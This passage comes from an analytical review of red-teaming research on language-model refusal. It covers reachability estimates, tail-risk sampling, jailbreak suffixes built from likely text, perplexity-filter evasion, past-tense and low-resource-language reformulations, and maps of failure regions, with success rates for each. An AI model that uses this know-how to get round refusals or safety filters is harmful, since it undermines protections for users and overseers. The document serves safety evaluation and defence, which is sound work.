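The loss is probably worst on the harmful branches, because helpful answers vary more in wording than refusals do. Suppose the toy model refuses with probability 0.98, and the tree keeps 99% of the probability at each of the seven later steps of the refusal. On the complying branch, suppose the top two tokens cover only 60% at each of those steps. The tree then covers 91% of the total probability but only 2.8% of the complying branch. If 90% of that branch is harmful regardless of wording, the tree gives an estimated harmful probability of 0.0005, when the true value is 0.018.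 Kapoor and colleagues don't report how much of the probability their trees covered.

### Four models that all refuse

They applied the method to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first as written and then in 18 fixed reformulations, such as fictional framings. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models tested, judged the openings. The table's third column gives the highest value across the 18 reformulations, and the last column counts a request as answered if any reformulation ever produced a harmful answer.

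| Model (2024) | Reachability, plain request | Reachability, worst of 18 | Attack success, any of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |

All four models refused every plain request under greedy decoding, yet Mistral's harmful reachability was 0.211, about 100 times Llama's. A user who sampled answers from Mistral would get a harmful opening about one time in five. The gap between Llama and the two Qwen models is much less informative, because 0.002 is tiny compared with the probability mass the trees may have left out.

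The models rank differently when requests are reformulated. Mistral drops from the highest reachability to the third highest, while the Qwen models rise from 0.004 to about 0.91. Only Llama keeps its rank. Low reachability on the plain request is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves when the request is reformulated.

Kapoor and colleagues checked the estimates against full answers. They put 30 of the requests through all 18 reformulations, sampled 100 answers to each of the resulting 540 prompts per model, and had a different judge model label the answers. The rank correlation between estimated reachability and the share of harmful answers was 0.53 for Llama, 0.61 for Mistral, 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The relationship remained positive in a regression that accounted for some requests and reformulations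 being easier than others.

The estimates can therefore help researchers choose which prompts to test further. But a rank correlation measures only their order, so it would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too low. The check also included no plain requests, although the comparison between 0.002 and 0.211 depends on them. Even if it had, 100 samples would have been too few for most of them, because at a probability of 0.002, 82% of requests would produce no harmful answer in 100 attempts.

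### Judging harm from eight tokens

Eight tokens are about six English words, so the judge has to predict whether the full answer would be harmful. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a partial answer may not yet be classifiable as harmful even if the full answer would be. In the prefilling tests by Qi and colleagues, only about half of the harmful openings of five to ten tokens led the aligned Llama-2-7B (2023) to a harmful answer, so a judge that labelled all such openings harmful would report about twice the true number of harmful answers. A judge can also miss harmful answers, because a neutral opening can lead to detailed instructions.

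*SentGuard* (2026), a detector designed for partial answers, gives some idea of how much text a judge needs. On five benchmarks, it processed between 5% and 27% of an answer before its first unsafe verdict. The average number of tokens it saved implies that it processed roughly 16 to 23 tokens, two to three times as many as the openings contain. The detector works sentence by sentence, so it may have processed some of those tokens only to reach the end of a sentence.

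The alternative is to judge only complete answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a program that always extends the most probable unfinished answer and applies a fixed test to each one it finishes. The total probability of the finished answers that fail the test is a lower bound on the probability of failure. Adding the probability of all the unfinished answers gives an upper bound. Both bounds are valid whenever the program stops, but limiting its running time leaves a wider gap between them. The researchers used the program to check five open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language.

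Long answers are much harder to bound this way. If each token of a 200-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The program would have to finish about 14 million such answers to account for 1% of the total probability.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Sampling avoids both problems, since each sample is a complete answer and can come from any part of the tree. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 plain harmful requests at a temperature of 1. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the judge model classified at least one answer as harmful.

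| Model | Greedy answer | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (2024) | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B (2025) | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The ranking of models depends on the number of samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

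The results also show that average reachability can mislead. If every request had the average of 0.002 that Kapoor and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 samples per request would contain about 20 harmful answers, and almost every request would produce at least one. But 26% of requests produced none. The two studies used different benchmarks and judges, but the likely explanation is that a minority of requests account for most of the harmful probability.

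With this many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would find harm in 63% of requests whose answers were all safe. The Olmo figure suggests that the judge was more accurate. Even if all of Olmo's flagged requests were mistakes, the error rate would be only about one in 50,000, which would explain flags on 18% of Llama's requests, not 74%. This assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on both models' answers.

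Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1 matched the model's most common response 90.3% of the time, and recommends ten samples when a test covers several temperatures. Ten samples can show what a model usually does, but they would almost always miss an answer it gives once in 10,000 attempts.

Drawing 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by sampling from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how much less likely it is under the original model. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

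To study rewording with this method, they had another language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around refusals. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about one in a million to 0.19 for Phi-4 and from 0.0002 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B. The higher figures are for the worst of the 25 rewordings, and estimates as low as one in a million are very uncertain. Even so, these results agree with those on reformulated prompts. The probability of a harmful response to one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another, even when nobody is trying to attack the model.

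### Decoding settings

The way a program chooses tokens also affects how much of the harmful probability a user encounters. Huang, Gupta and colleagues examined this in 2023 by sampling answers under different decoding settings. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024), sampled answers were significantly more toxic on average than greedy ones for every model tested.

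Lin, Suri and colleagues also found that minor changes in settings can greatly alter how vulnerable a model appears. They test whether any single harmful answer is more likely than a threshold scaled to the typical probability of answers of that length. Harmful reachability instead adds up the probabilities of all harmful answers. A thousand harmful answers with a probability of 0.0001 each give a reachability of 0.1, although each might fall below the threshold.

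### Forecasting the riskiest queries

A test may contain a few thousand queries, while a popular model receives billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model shows a given behaviour. They then define Q(n) as the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Drawing on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, they assume that for large *n*

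−ln Q(n) = c · n^(−s)

and fit the constants *c* and *s* to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ of drawing a harmful response, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the probability rises to 10^−2.67, or about 0.002, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and to 10^−1.78, or about 0.017, for the worst of 100,000. The model could look safe in a test of 1,000 queries and still give a harmful response to some query in deployment about once in 60 attempts.

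Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku (both 2024) and their base models, using automatically generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and these were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries.

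Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for harm, because a researcher can compute it without sampling. Real harmful answers can take many other forms. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024), Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed 0.5.

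The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. Attackers who adapt to a model's refusals violate this assumption, and the rewording results suggest that small changes in phrasing could violate it too. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, a much smaller increase than going from the test to billions of queries.

### Repeated attempts

Reachability should also predict how quickly repeated attempts succeed. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, then *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. The average failure rate over many requests falls much more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. Suppose half the requests have a *p* of 0.1 and half have a *p* of 0.001. After 100 attempts at each, 45% of all requests remain unanswered. If every request had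 the average *p* of about 0.05, only 0.6% would remain unanswered.

Earlier researchers described the resulting curve as a power law, in which the unanswered share falls in proportion to N^(−ν) with a constant exponent ν. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent grows with *N*, and proposes a formula borrowed from the physics of particles crossing energy barriers:

p = min(1, exp(−a − η/T))

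Here *a* is a barrier that is fixed for each request, η is an additional barrier that varies randomly between attempts, and T is the temperature. For each request, η follows an exponential distribution. Across requests, *a* and the logarithm of that distribution's rate each follow a bell curve. Five numbers describe a model: the mean and spread of each bell curve, and the correlation between *a* and the log rate.

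Biroli fitted these numbers to results from up to 100 attempts per request, then predicted the share of requests still unanswered after up to 10,000 attempts. The typical error was about 23% on the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 (2024). A rival formula that leads to a power law was off by about 66% and 95%, respectively. Some researchers had reported that the curve eventually turns exponential. Biroli attributes this to the small number of requests in the benchmark, because once only the hardest request remains, the curve follows that request's exponential decline.

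In the formula, temperature divides η but leaves *a* unchanged. For an attempt with an *a* of 2.14, the average for the aligned Qwen2.5-7B, and a total barrier of 4.4, *p* is 0.012. At a temperature of 2, the formula gives a *p* of 0.038. If temperature divided the whole barrier, as it divides the refusal margin, *p* would be 0.11. At four new temperatures, the formula's predictions had errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than predictions that divided the whole barrier. Raising the temperature therefore seems to increase the probability of harmful output less than the logits at a single token would suggest.

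In most of the experiments, Biroli added random noise to the model's internal encoding of the request before each attempt, so the attempts were not repeated samples of a plain request. The five numbers therefore describe resistance to this kind of disturbance. Comparisons between models are loose because Biroli chose the strength of the noise separately for each one.

The judge models are another weakness. One flagged 4.4% of the answers as harmful and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. In a blind audit of 500 answers from the 3-billion-parameter model, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. They also found harm in 3% of the answers that both judges had passed. Since the judges passed about 95% of answers, they may have missed more harmful answers than they caught. The formula fitted both judges' curves well, so the evidence for the shape of the curve is fairly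 good, but the actual rates of harm remain uncertain.

### What Wolf and colleagues proved

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves its result only within a particular framework. People sometimes cite it as proof that a long enough prompt can make any behaviour with a non-zero probability almost certain. A commenter on the essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* made this claim, then reread the paper and withdrew it. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract refers to "any behavior that has a finite probability", although it also says that the result holds within the framework.

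In that framework, every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The model's distribution over text, before any prompt, is a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

The weight α is greater than zero, and the ill-behaved component must meet two conditions. First, the average score of its next sentence must be at most γ, a fixed negative number, after every possible prompt. Second, the KL divergence of its next-sentence distribution from that of P₊ must stay above a fixed β on average, however many sentences it has already written.

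The theorem states that for any ε > 0, there is then a prompt after which the average score of the whole model's next sentence is below γ + ε. The required length, in sentences, is

(1/β) · [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

In the proof, the prompt shifts the mixture's weights towards P₋. Each sentence in the style of P₋ is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊, so it multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β. Suppose ln(1/α) is 20 and β is 10, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's LLaMA models. The ill-behaved component, P₋, starts with odds of about one to 500 million, and two sentences make the odds even. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives 2.6 sentences.

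The theorem limits an average score, so it doesn't imply that bad behaviour becomes almost certain. For example, if harmful sentences score −1, all others score 0, and γ is −0.2, the ill-behaved component may write a harmful sentence only 20% of the time. The theorem guarantees little more than that rate for the whole model. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, whereas a harmful answer may need many.

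A non-zero probability of harmful output isn't enough for the theorem to apply either. A model could write a harmful sentence with a probability of one in a million, regardless of what comes before. No prompt would make harm more likely, and the model would have no component that stays harmful from one sentence to the next, which the theorem requires. For the same reason, harmful reachability on a particular request can't serve as the value of α, which is the weight of a whole pattern of behaviour before any prompt.

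Another commenter on the essay objected that the existence of a harmful prompt doesn't make defence infeasible. Every password system has an input that opens it, and the system is secure if finding that input is impractical. This is a fair objection to the theorem alone, but Wolf and colleagues also showed that such prompts can be easy to find. They trained a copy of the aligned Llama-2-13B (2023) to express undesirable traits, such as disagreeableness, and used its sentences as prompts for the original, which took on the trait within a few sentences. The copy is only a stand-in for P₋, so the experiment doesn't establish that real models are mixtures of this kind, and expressing a disagreeable personality is very different from giving instructions for a weapon.

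Where the conditions hold, making the harmful component rarer gives little protection, because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. With β at 10, reducing α by a factor of 1,000 adds only 0.7 of a sentence to the prompt. Safety training could even shorten the required prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times higher in the aligned model than in its base model, and they conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

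## Whether following likely text finds the gaps in refusal

Rewording a request can raise the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to nearly one in five, and nobody can test every wording. A model's probabilities might help researchers choose which wordings to test. They could concentrate on requests whose text has a high probability under the model, or on requests with high harmful reachability, meaning that harmful answers are likely to follow.

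### Additions made of likely text

Besides measuring the refusal margin, Li and Liu looked for short pieces of text that close it when added to a harmful request. They built these additions from tokens to which the model assigns fairly high probability. They found the additions on the smallest model in each of three families, then used them unchanged on the larger models. The tests covered 520 harmful requests and 13 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families (2024 and 2025). An attack counted as successful only if a judge model rated the answer as compliant and on topic.

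For comparison, Li and Liu used random characters and strings optimised with a model's gradients. The optimised strings usually look like gibberish. All three kinds of addition ended with a short phrase of agreement. The table gives average success rates in percent. "Eight combined" counts a request as answered if any of eight different additions worked, and the last two columns give that rate with a defence in place.

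| Kind of addition | One addition | Eight combined | Eight, with perplexity filter | Eight, with filter on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 31.7 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 6.1 |
| Gradient-found strings | 31.0 | 64.7 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Likely text | 31.0 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 17.5 |

Likely text on its own did no better than random characters, and the phrase of agreement accounts for much of the success in every row. In the main comparison, the phrase that followed the random characters worked 35.0% of the time by itself, averaged over the models. It worked 33.2% of the time with random characters in front of it and 34.5% with a gradient-found string, so neither improved on the phrase alone. The likely-text additions ended with a different phrase, which worked 25.5% of the time by itself, so the likely text contributed about five percentage points.

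The clear advantage came from combining eight additions. If each addition had an independent 31% chance of success on every request, at least one of the eight would succeed 95% of the time. All three kinds fall short of 95% because additions of the same kind tend to fail on the same requests. The correlation between the successes of two additions averaged 0.54 for random characters, 0.40 for gradient-found strings and 0.22 for likely text.

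Li and Liu attribute their advantage to this variety, and they acknowledge that their setup produced some of it. Their eight additions came from two methods with several different objectives, whereas the gradient-found strings differed only in their random seeds. A more varied set of gradient-found strings might have reduced the advantage, so we can't attribute all of it to likelihood.

The advantage of likely text also depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-72B (2024), eight likely-text additions succeeded for 37.9% of requests, compared with 4.6% for gradient-found strings and 2.1% for random characters. On the two smaller Gemma models, the gradient-found strings did better. A stricter judge would have lowered all the averages, to an estimated 58.0%, 50.3% and 43.8%, without changing their order.

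The additions also worked on much larger models in the same family, but less often. The eight found on Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded for 95.2% of requests on that model, 82.9% on the 7-billion-parameter version and 37.9% on the 72-billion one. Results outside the three families were mixed. On Mistral-7B v0.3 (2024), six additions combined succeeded for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.7% for a phrase of agreement alone. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025), the best addition found on Qwen reached 50.4%, compared with 41.5% for a phrase alone, but additions found on Llama and Gemma did far worse than the phrase. On Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), the rate was 5.4% with the additions and 4.0% with the phrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

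### A random choice among likely tokens

None of these results shows that likelihood helped find the gaps, because Li and Liu also chose tokens for their effect on the margin. To separate the two, they took 100 requests per model and measured how far each likely token closed the margin. They then compared a random choice among these tokens with the token their scoring method ranked highest. The table gives the average closure in logits, and a negative number means the margin widened.

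| Model family | Random likely token | Token chosen for its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Gemma | −1.4 | +2.5 |
| Qwen | −0.9 | +4.8 |

In Gemma and Qwen, a typical likely token raised the odds of the refusing token against the complying one, by a factor of about 4 in Gemma and 2.5 in Qwen. The chosen tokens lowered those odds by factors of about 12 and 120, respectively, so likelihood alone did not locate the gaps in these two models.

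The Llama result is weak evidence either way. Only about two tokens per request passed the likelihood threshold, so choosing at random often gave the same token as the scoring method.

Single tokens also have a limited effect where the margin is wide. Li and Liu measured a median margin of 12.7 logits for Llama-3.2-1B, so narrowing it by 2.1 logits would leave most of it in place. By contrast, 4.8 logits is more than three times the median margin for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

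The difference was smaller for complete attacks. Li and Liu built whole additions by choosing at random from the likely tokens at every step, then added the usual phrase of agreement. Choosing tokens for their effect instead raised the success rate by only 2 to 10 percentage points on Llama and Qwen, and made no measurable difference on Gemma. This doesn't show that likelihood is a good guide, because the phrase alone works on many requests and would work whatever came before it.

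The experiment varies how likely tokens are chosen but doesn't measure unlikely tokens in the same way. If a random unlikely token widened the margin by 3 logits on average, likely text would be the better place to look for gaps, even though most of it makes refusal stronger. A full test would measure likely and unlikely tokens, each chosen both at random and for their effect.

### What a perplexity filter catches

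Likelihood has a much clearer effect on detection. The perplexity of a text with *n* tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln P(tᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 23 is typical of Li and Liu's additions. It means that the model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 23, as a geometric mean. The gradient-found strings had a median perplexity of 29,885. Most of the likely-text additions had perplexities 1,000 to 10,000 times lower, although a few were as high as 720 or even 3,086.

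The filter in the table rejects any input whose overall perplexity exceeds 1,000. It stopped nearly all the strings found with gradients and almost none of the likely text. But it also let through most of the random characters, so text can pass this filter without being at all natural.

Averaging explains part of this. If a request has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 30, adding 22 tokens with a perplexity of 29,885 raises the perplexity of the whole input to about 1,120, just over the threshold. The random additions were longer, at about 85 tokens, but their perplexity was only 871, so adding them to the same request raises the perplexity of the whole input to only about 460.

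Li and Liu suggest that a defender could score only the added text, with a lower threshold, but they did not test this. The defender would have to work out where the original request ends. A lower threshold would probably also block some legitimate input, such as unusual names, computer code and languages the model handles poorly.

Filtering the model's answers avoids these problems. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, checks whether the answer is harmful, so a natural-sounding request gives an attacker no advantage. It cut the success rates of all three kinds of addition by roughly 50 to 60 percentage points. Likely text still succeeded most often, which Li and Liu again attribute to the variety of the additions.

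### Searching by reachability

Kapoor and colleagues tested the other approach, which ranks requests by their harmful reachability. In the simplest case, they chose the reformulation with the highest estimated reachability from the 18 they had for each request. This produced harmful answers 2.6 times as often as choosing a reformulation at random for Mistral-7B, 4.9 times for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 6.7 times for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.4 times for Qwen2.5-7B (all 2024).

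Kapoor and colleagues also tried reachability in automated red-teaming, where one model repeatedly rewrites a request to another and a program decides which versions to keep. Normally a judge model rates the versions. They replaced its ratings with reachability and compared the two searches in 120 runs per model. The table gives the percentage of runs that found a successful attack. In the last column, they also used reachability to choose the one version that the search returned.

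| Model | Judge-guided | Reachability-guided | Either search | Reachability also chose the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 57.0 | 58.3 | 78.4 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (2025) | 64.2 | 73.3 | 81.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 33.3 | 38.3 | 51.7 | 17.5 |
| Mistral-7B (2024) | 65.8 | 62.5 | 74.2 | 36.7 |

The two searches succeeded about equally often, and each found failures that the other missed. In 8% to 22% of runs, depending on the model, the reachability-guided search succeeded and the judge-guided search did not. The reverse happened in 8% to 20% of runs. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that reachability carries information that the judge's ratings lack.

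Chance could produce some of the same pattern. Two searches with identical guidance but different random seeds would also succeed on different requests, so running both would find more than running one. Running two judge-guided searches would show how much of the gain comes from reachability and how much from trying twice. The Llama figures also need some care, because the reported shares for the combined result fit 51 runs rather than 120.

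Reachability was clearly worse than the judge at choosing the final result. Using reachability for this choice cut the success rate by 21 to 42 percentage points, even though the search had already found a working attack. One likely reason is that the estimate covers only the first eight tokens. An opening can be very likely and look harmful, yet lead to an answer below the top score required for success. The comparison also favours the judge because the same judge defined success, so if any version had earned the top score, the judge would choose it.

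In both experiments, reachability ranked requests that came from another source. A researcher can use it to choose which of 18 wordings to test further, but not to find a new wording that nobody has thought of.

### Requests in rare languages

Some of the gaps may lie in text to which the model assigns low probability. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue that models' abilities extend further than their safety training, which they call mismatched generalisation. Their argument predicts gaps wherever a model is competent and safety data are sparse, regardless of how probable the text is.

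Languages with little training data are a natural test. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 openly harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers scored a sample of the answers for harm and for whether the model had understood the request. The table gives the results as percentages, English first and Yoruba second.

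| Model | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 69 / 55 | 13 / 6 | 98 / 92 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 47 / 1 | 18 / 41 | 50 / 72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 38 / 0 | 16 / 31 | 74 / 31 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 34 / 1 | 13 / 1 | 99 / 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 21 / 0 | 34 / 11 | 82 / 8 |
| Aya 101 (2024) | 5 / 0 | 60 / 25 | 68 / 28 |

Five of the six models refused almost nothing in Yoruba, but only GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers more often than in English. The other three of those five gave them less often because they rarely understood the request. Some of their answers repeated the prompt or consisted of unrelated stock phrases. A benchmark that counted only harmful answers would rank Qwen3-32B as the safest of the six in Yoruba, even though it understood only 8% of the requests.

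GPT-4o mini fits mismatched generalisation best, because it understood most of the Yoruba requests but refused only 1% of them. Its score for understanding English is oddly low, at 50%. The annotators may have counted some of its refusals as failures to understand, in which case the understanding scores are not fully comparable between models.

Nigerian Pidgin makes it easier to tell a failure to refuse from a failure to understand, because it shares much of its vocabulary with English. Qwen3-32B understood 87% of the Pidgin requests, compared with 99% in English. Its refusals fell only from 34% to 27%, but its harmful answers rose from 13% to 28%. Gemini 2.0 Flash kept most of its refusals in both languages, so the gap isn't inevitable.

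Developers have since closed part of this gap. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) cites a 2023 result in which a model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili. It also summarises a re-test of newer commercial models, *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026). In that re-test, translating a single request had largely stopped working, but conversations over several turns still produced harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language.

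Onuoha and colleagues connect this pattern to the available data. They examined 21 safety resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, checking each language separately. They found no self-harm data in Hausa, and the only Hausa data on sexual content was translated. The only multi-turn data for Hausa and Swahili came from one project, which generated the conversations in English and machine-translated them. Its Hausa policy documents scored 66 for translation quality, below the project's threshold of 70, while the Swahili ones scored 93.

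The connection is plausible but indirect, because developers also train on private data that outsiders can't audit. Multi-turn attacks also work well in English. Anyanwu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues in which models were about 71% more vulnerable in English after five turns than after one. The remaining failures in rare languages may therefore be due as much to the multiple turns as to the language.

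### Tense and language in newer models

A rare language can also make a model safer. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 harmful requests about situations in West Africa, such as local fraud schemes. They put each one in English and Hausa, and phrased it as a question about the past, the present or the future. Native speakers wrote the Hausa versions. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated safe.

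| Model (2025) | English: past | Present | Future | Hausa: past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.7 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.3 | 26.7 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 48.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 56.7 | 21.7 | 48.3 | 76.7 |

For present-tense requests, switching to Hausa halved GPT-5.1's rate of safe answers but slightly raised the other two models' rates. Across all four phrasings, including one that mixed past and future, Claude Opus 4.5 gave safe answers to 44.6% of the Hausa requests and 37.1% of the English ones. Said and Sani suggest that Claude refuses more when it is uncertain. They did not test this explanation directly, and the difference is 18 requests out of 240. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that refusal is always weakest on unlikely text.

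Tense had a larger and more consistent effect. Across the three models and both languages, 15.6% of answers to past-tense prompts were safe, compared with 40.0% for present-tense prompts and 57.2% for future-tense prompts.

English questions about the past and the future are both ordinary text, and any difference in their perplexity is probably small. Yet questions about the past got far fewer safe answers than questions in the present tense, while questions about the future got more. Refusal training can therefore have gaps in ordinary text that a perplexity filter would not detect, but a researcher who followed likelihood would have had no reason to try the past before the future.

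Part of the difference may come from the content of the answers. A question about the past has a factual answer, which can include methods that worked, while a question about the future invites speculation, which could be less harmful even if the model were equally willing to answer both. Many of the topics, such as cheating in exams, are also ones a model might reasonably discuss, which may explain why even present-tense requests got safe answers less than half the time.

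### How much variety safety data need

If thin coverage causes the gaps, adding varied examples should close them while the likelihood of the test requests stays the same. In *TAP*, Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on the diffusion model LLaDA-8B (2025). They added a component that decides whether to answer, wait, ask for clarification or refuse, and trained it on different sets of unsafe prompts. They then tested it on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which also contains harmless ones.

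After training on a narrow set of 456 prompts, the model recognised 20.5% of the unsafe test prompts. After training on a more varied set of 2,851, it recognised all of them. Variety mattered more than quantity, since training on only 500 prompts sampled from the varied set raised recognition to 99.5%. The test prompts were the same each time, so their wording and likelihood cannot explain the improvement.

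Some of the improvement came from familiarity with the benchmark. When Preeti and colleagues removed the training prompts taken from XSTest, recognition fell to 89%, still more than four times the original figure. The experiment also measures four-way classification by a separate component, so an ordinary chat model, which refuses in words, could need more data.

### Maps of failure regions

Researchers can also look for gaps without using the model's probabilities. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mapped requests by how indirectly they are phrased and how much authority the person asking claims to have. They divided the map into 625 cells and used 15,000 queries per model to fill as many as they could, keeping the most harmful result in each cell. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a cell as a failure if its score was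 above 0.5.

| Model | Cells filled | Failures | Share of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 394 | 370 | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 227 | 146 | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 452 | 0 | 0% |

The failures formed one almost unbroken region in Llama-3-8B and scattered patches in gpt-oss-20b. Munshi and colleagues take this as evidence that failures occupy extended regions rather than isolated points. But each cell records the worst answer the search found there, so a map that is 93.9% red means that almost every combination of indirectness and authority contains at least one wording that produces a failure. Most wordings in those cells could still lead to refusals.

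GPT-5 mini's scores averaged 0.47 and never exceeded 0.50, which Munshi and colleagues describe as a hard ceiling. The scoring method may have produced this ceiling. The judges' yes-or-no votes make up half of each score and their numerical scores make up the other half, so an answer that both judges vote safe can't score above 0.50. If so, the average of 0.47 doesn't mean that the model's answers were moderately harmful.

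In one test, 76.5% of the failing cells still failed with a perplexity filter in front of Llama-3-8B. Most of the failures on this map could therefore be reached with text likely enough for the filter to accept.

Munshi and colleagues also argue mathematically that no filter or rewriting step can erase such a region if it changes its output smoothly and leaves safe requests alone. If the harm score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and the defence stretches distances by at most *K*, then

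harm after defence ≥ 0.5 − L · K · (distance to the nearest safe request)

They estimate *L* at 6.75 and, for the perplexity filter, *K* at 21.39, so the bound is 0.5 − 144 × distance, which reaches zero at a distance of 0.0035. A cell on the map is 0.04 wide, so if distance is measured on the map, the bound gives no information about most of any region. The experiments also give no evidence that the regions are permanent. When another model rewrote each request according to a set of principles, only 27.3% of the failing cells still failed, mostly because the search could fill far fewer cells.

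### What "systematic" would require

If these gaps are systematic, they recur across requests, models and training runs. Likelihood is a systematic guide to them only if it also predicts where they recur.

There is good evidence that the same gaps recur across requests. Li and Liu found their additions using 50 of the 520 requests, and the eight combined worked about as well on the other 470 (77.0%) as on the original 50 (75.8%). The same additions, unchanged, also averaged 75.8% on a second benchmark of 200 requests.

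Different models also share some gaps. In Said and Sani's experiment, 41.7% of the prompts drew an unsafe answer from all three models. If the models had failed independently at their overall rates, the figure would have been about 27%. Some overlap is expected because some requests are milder than others.

Munshi and colleagues used fewer queries to map five more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and Mistral Large 3 (2025), and found 28 cells that failed in all five. If failures were scattered independently at the same rates, we would expect fewer than one such cell. But similar searches tend to visit similar cells. The sets of cells filled for any two models overlapped by 48% to 69%. The overlap between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was 50%, so on this measure two generations from one developer were no more alike than models from different companies.

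It is harder to establish whether the same gaps recur across training runs. Munshi and colleagues ran their search three times on each of the five models without retraining them, so the repeats test only the search. The number of failing cells still varied a great deal for some models, with a mean of 146 and a standard deviation of 77 for Mistral Large 3. A map that changes this much between searches can't reliably show whether two versions of a model have the same gaps.

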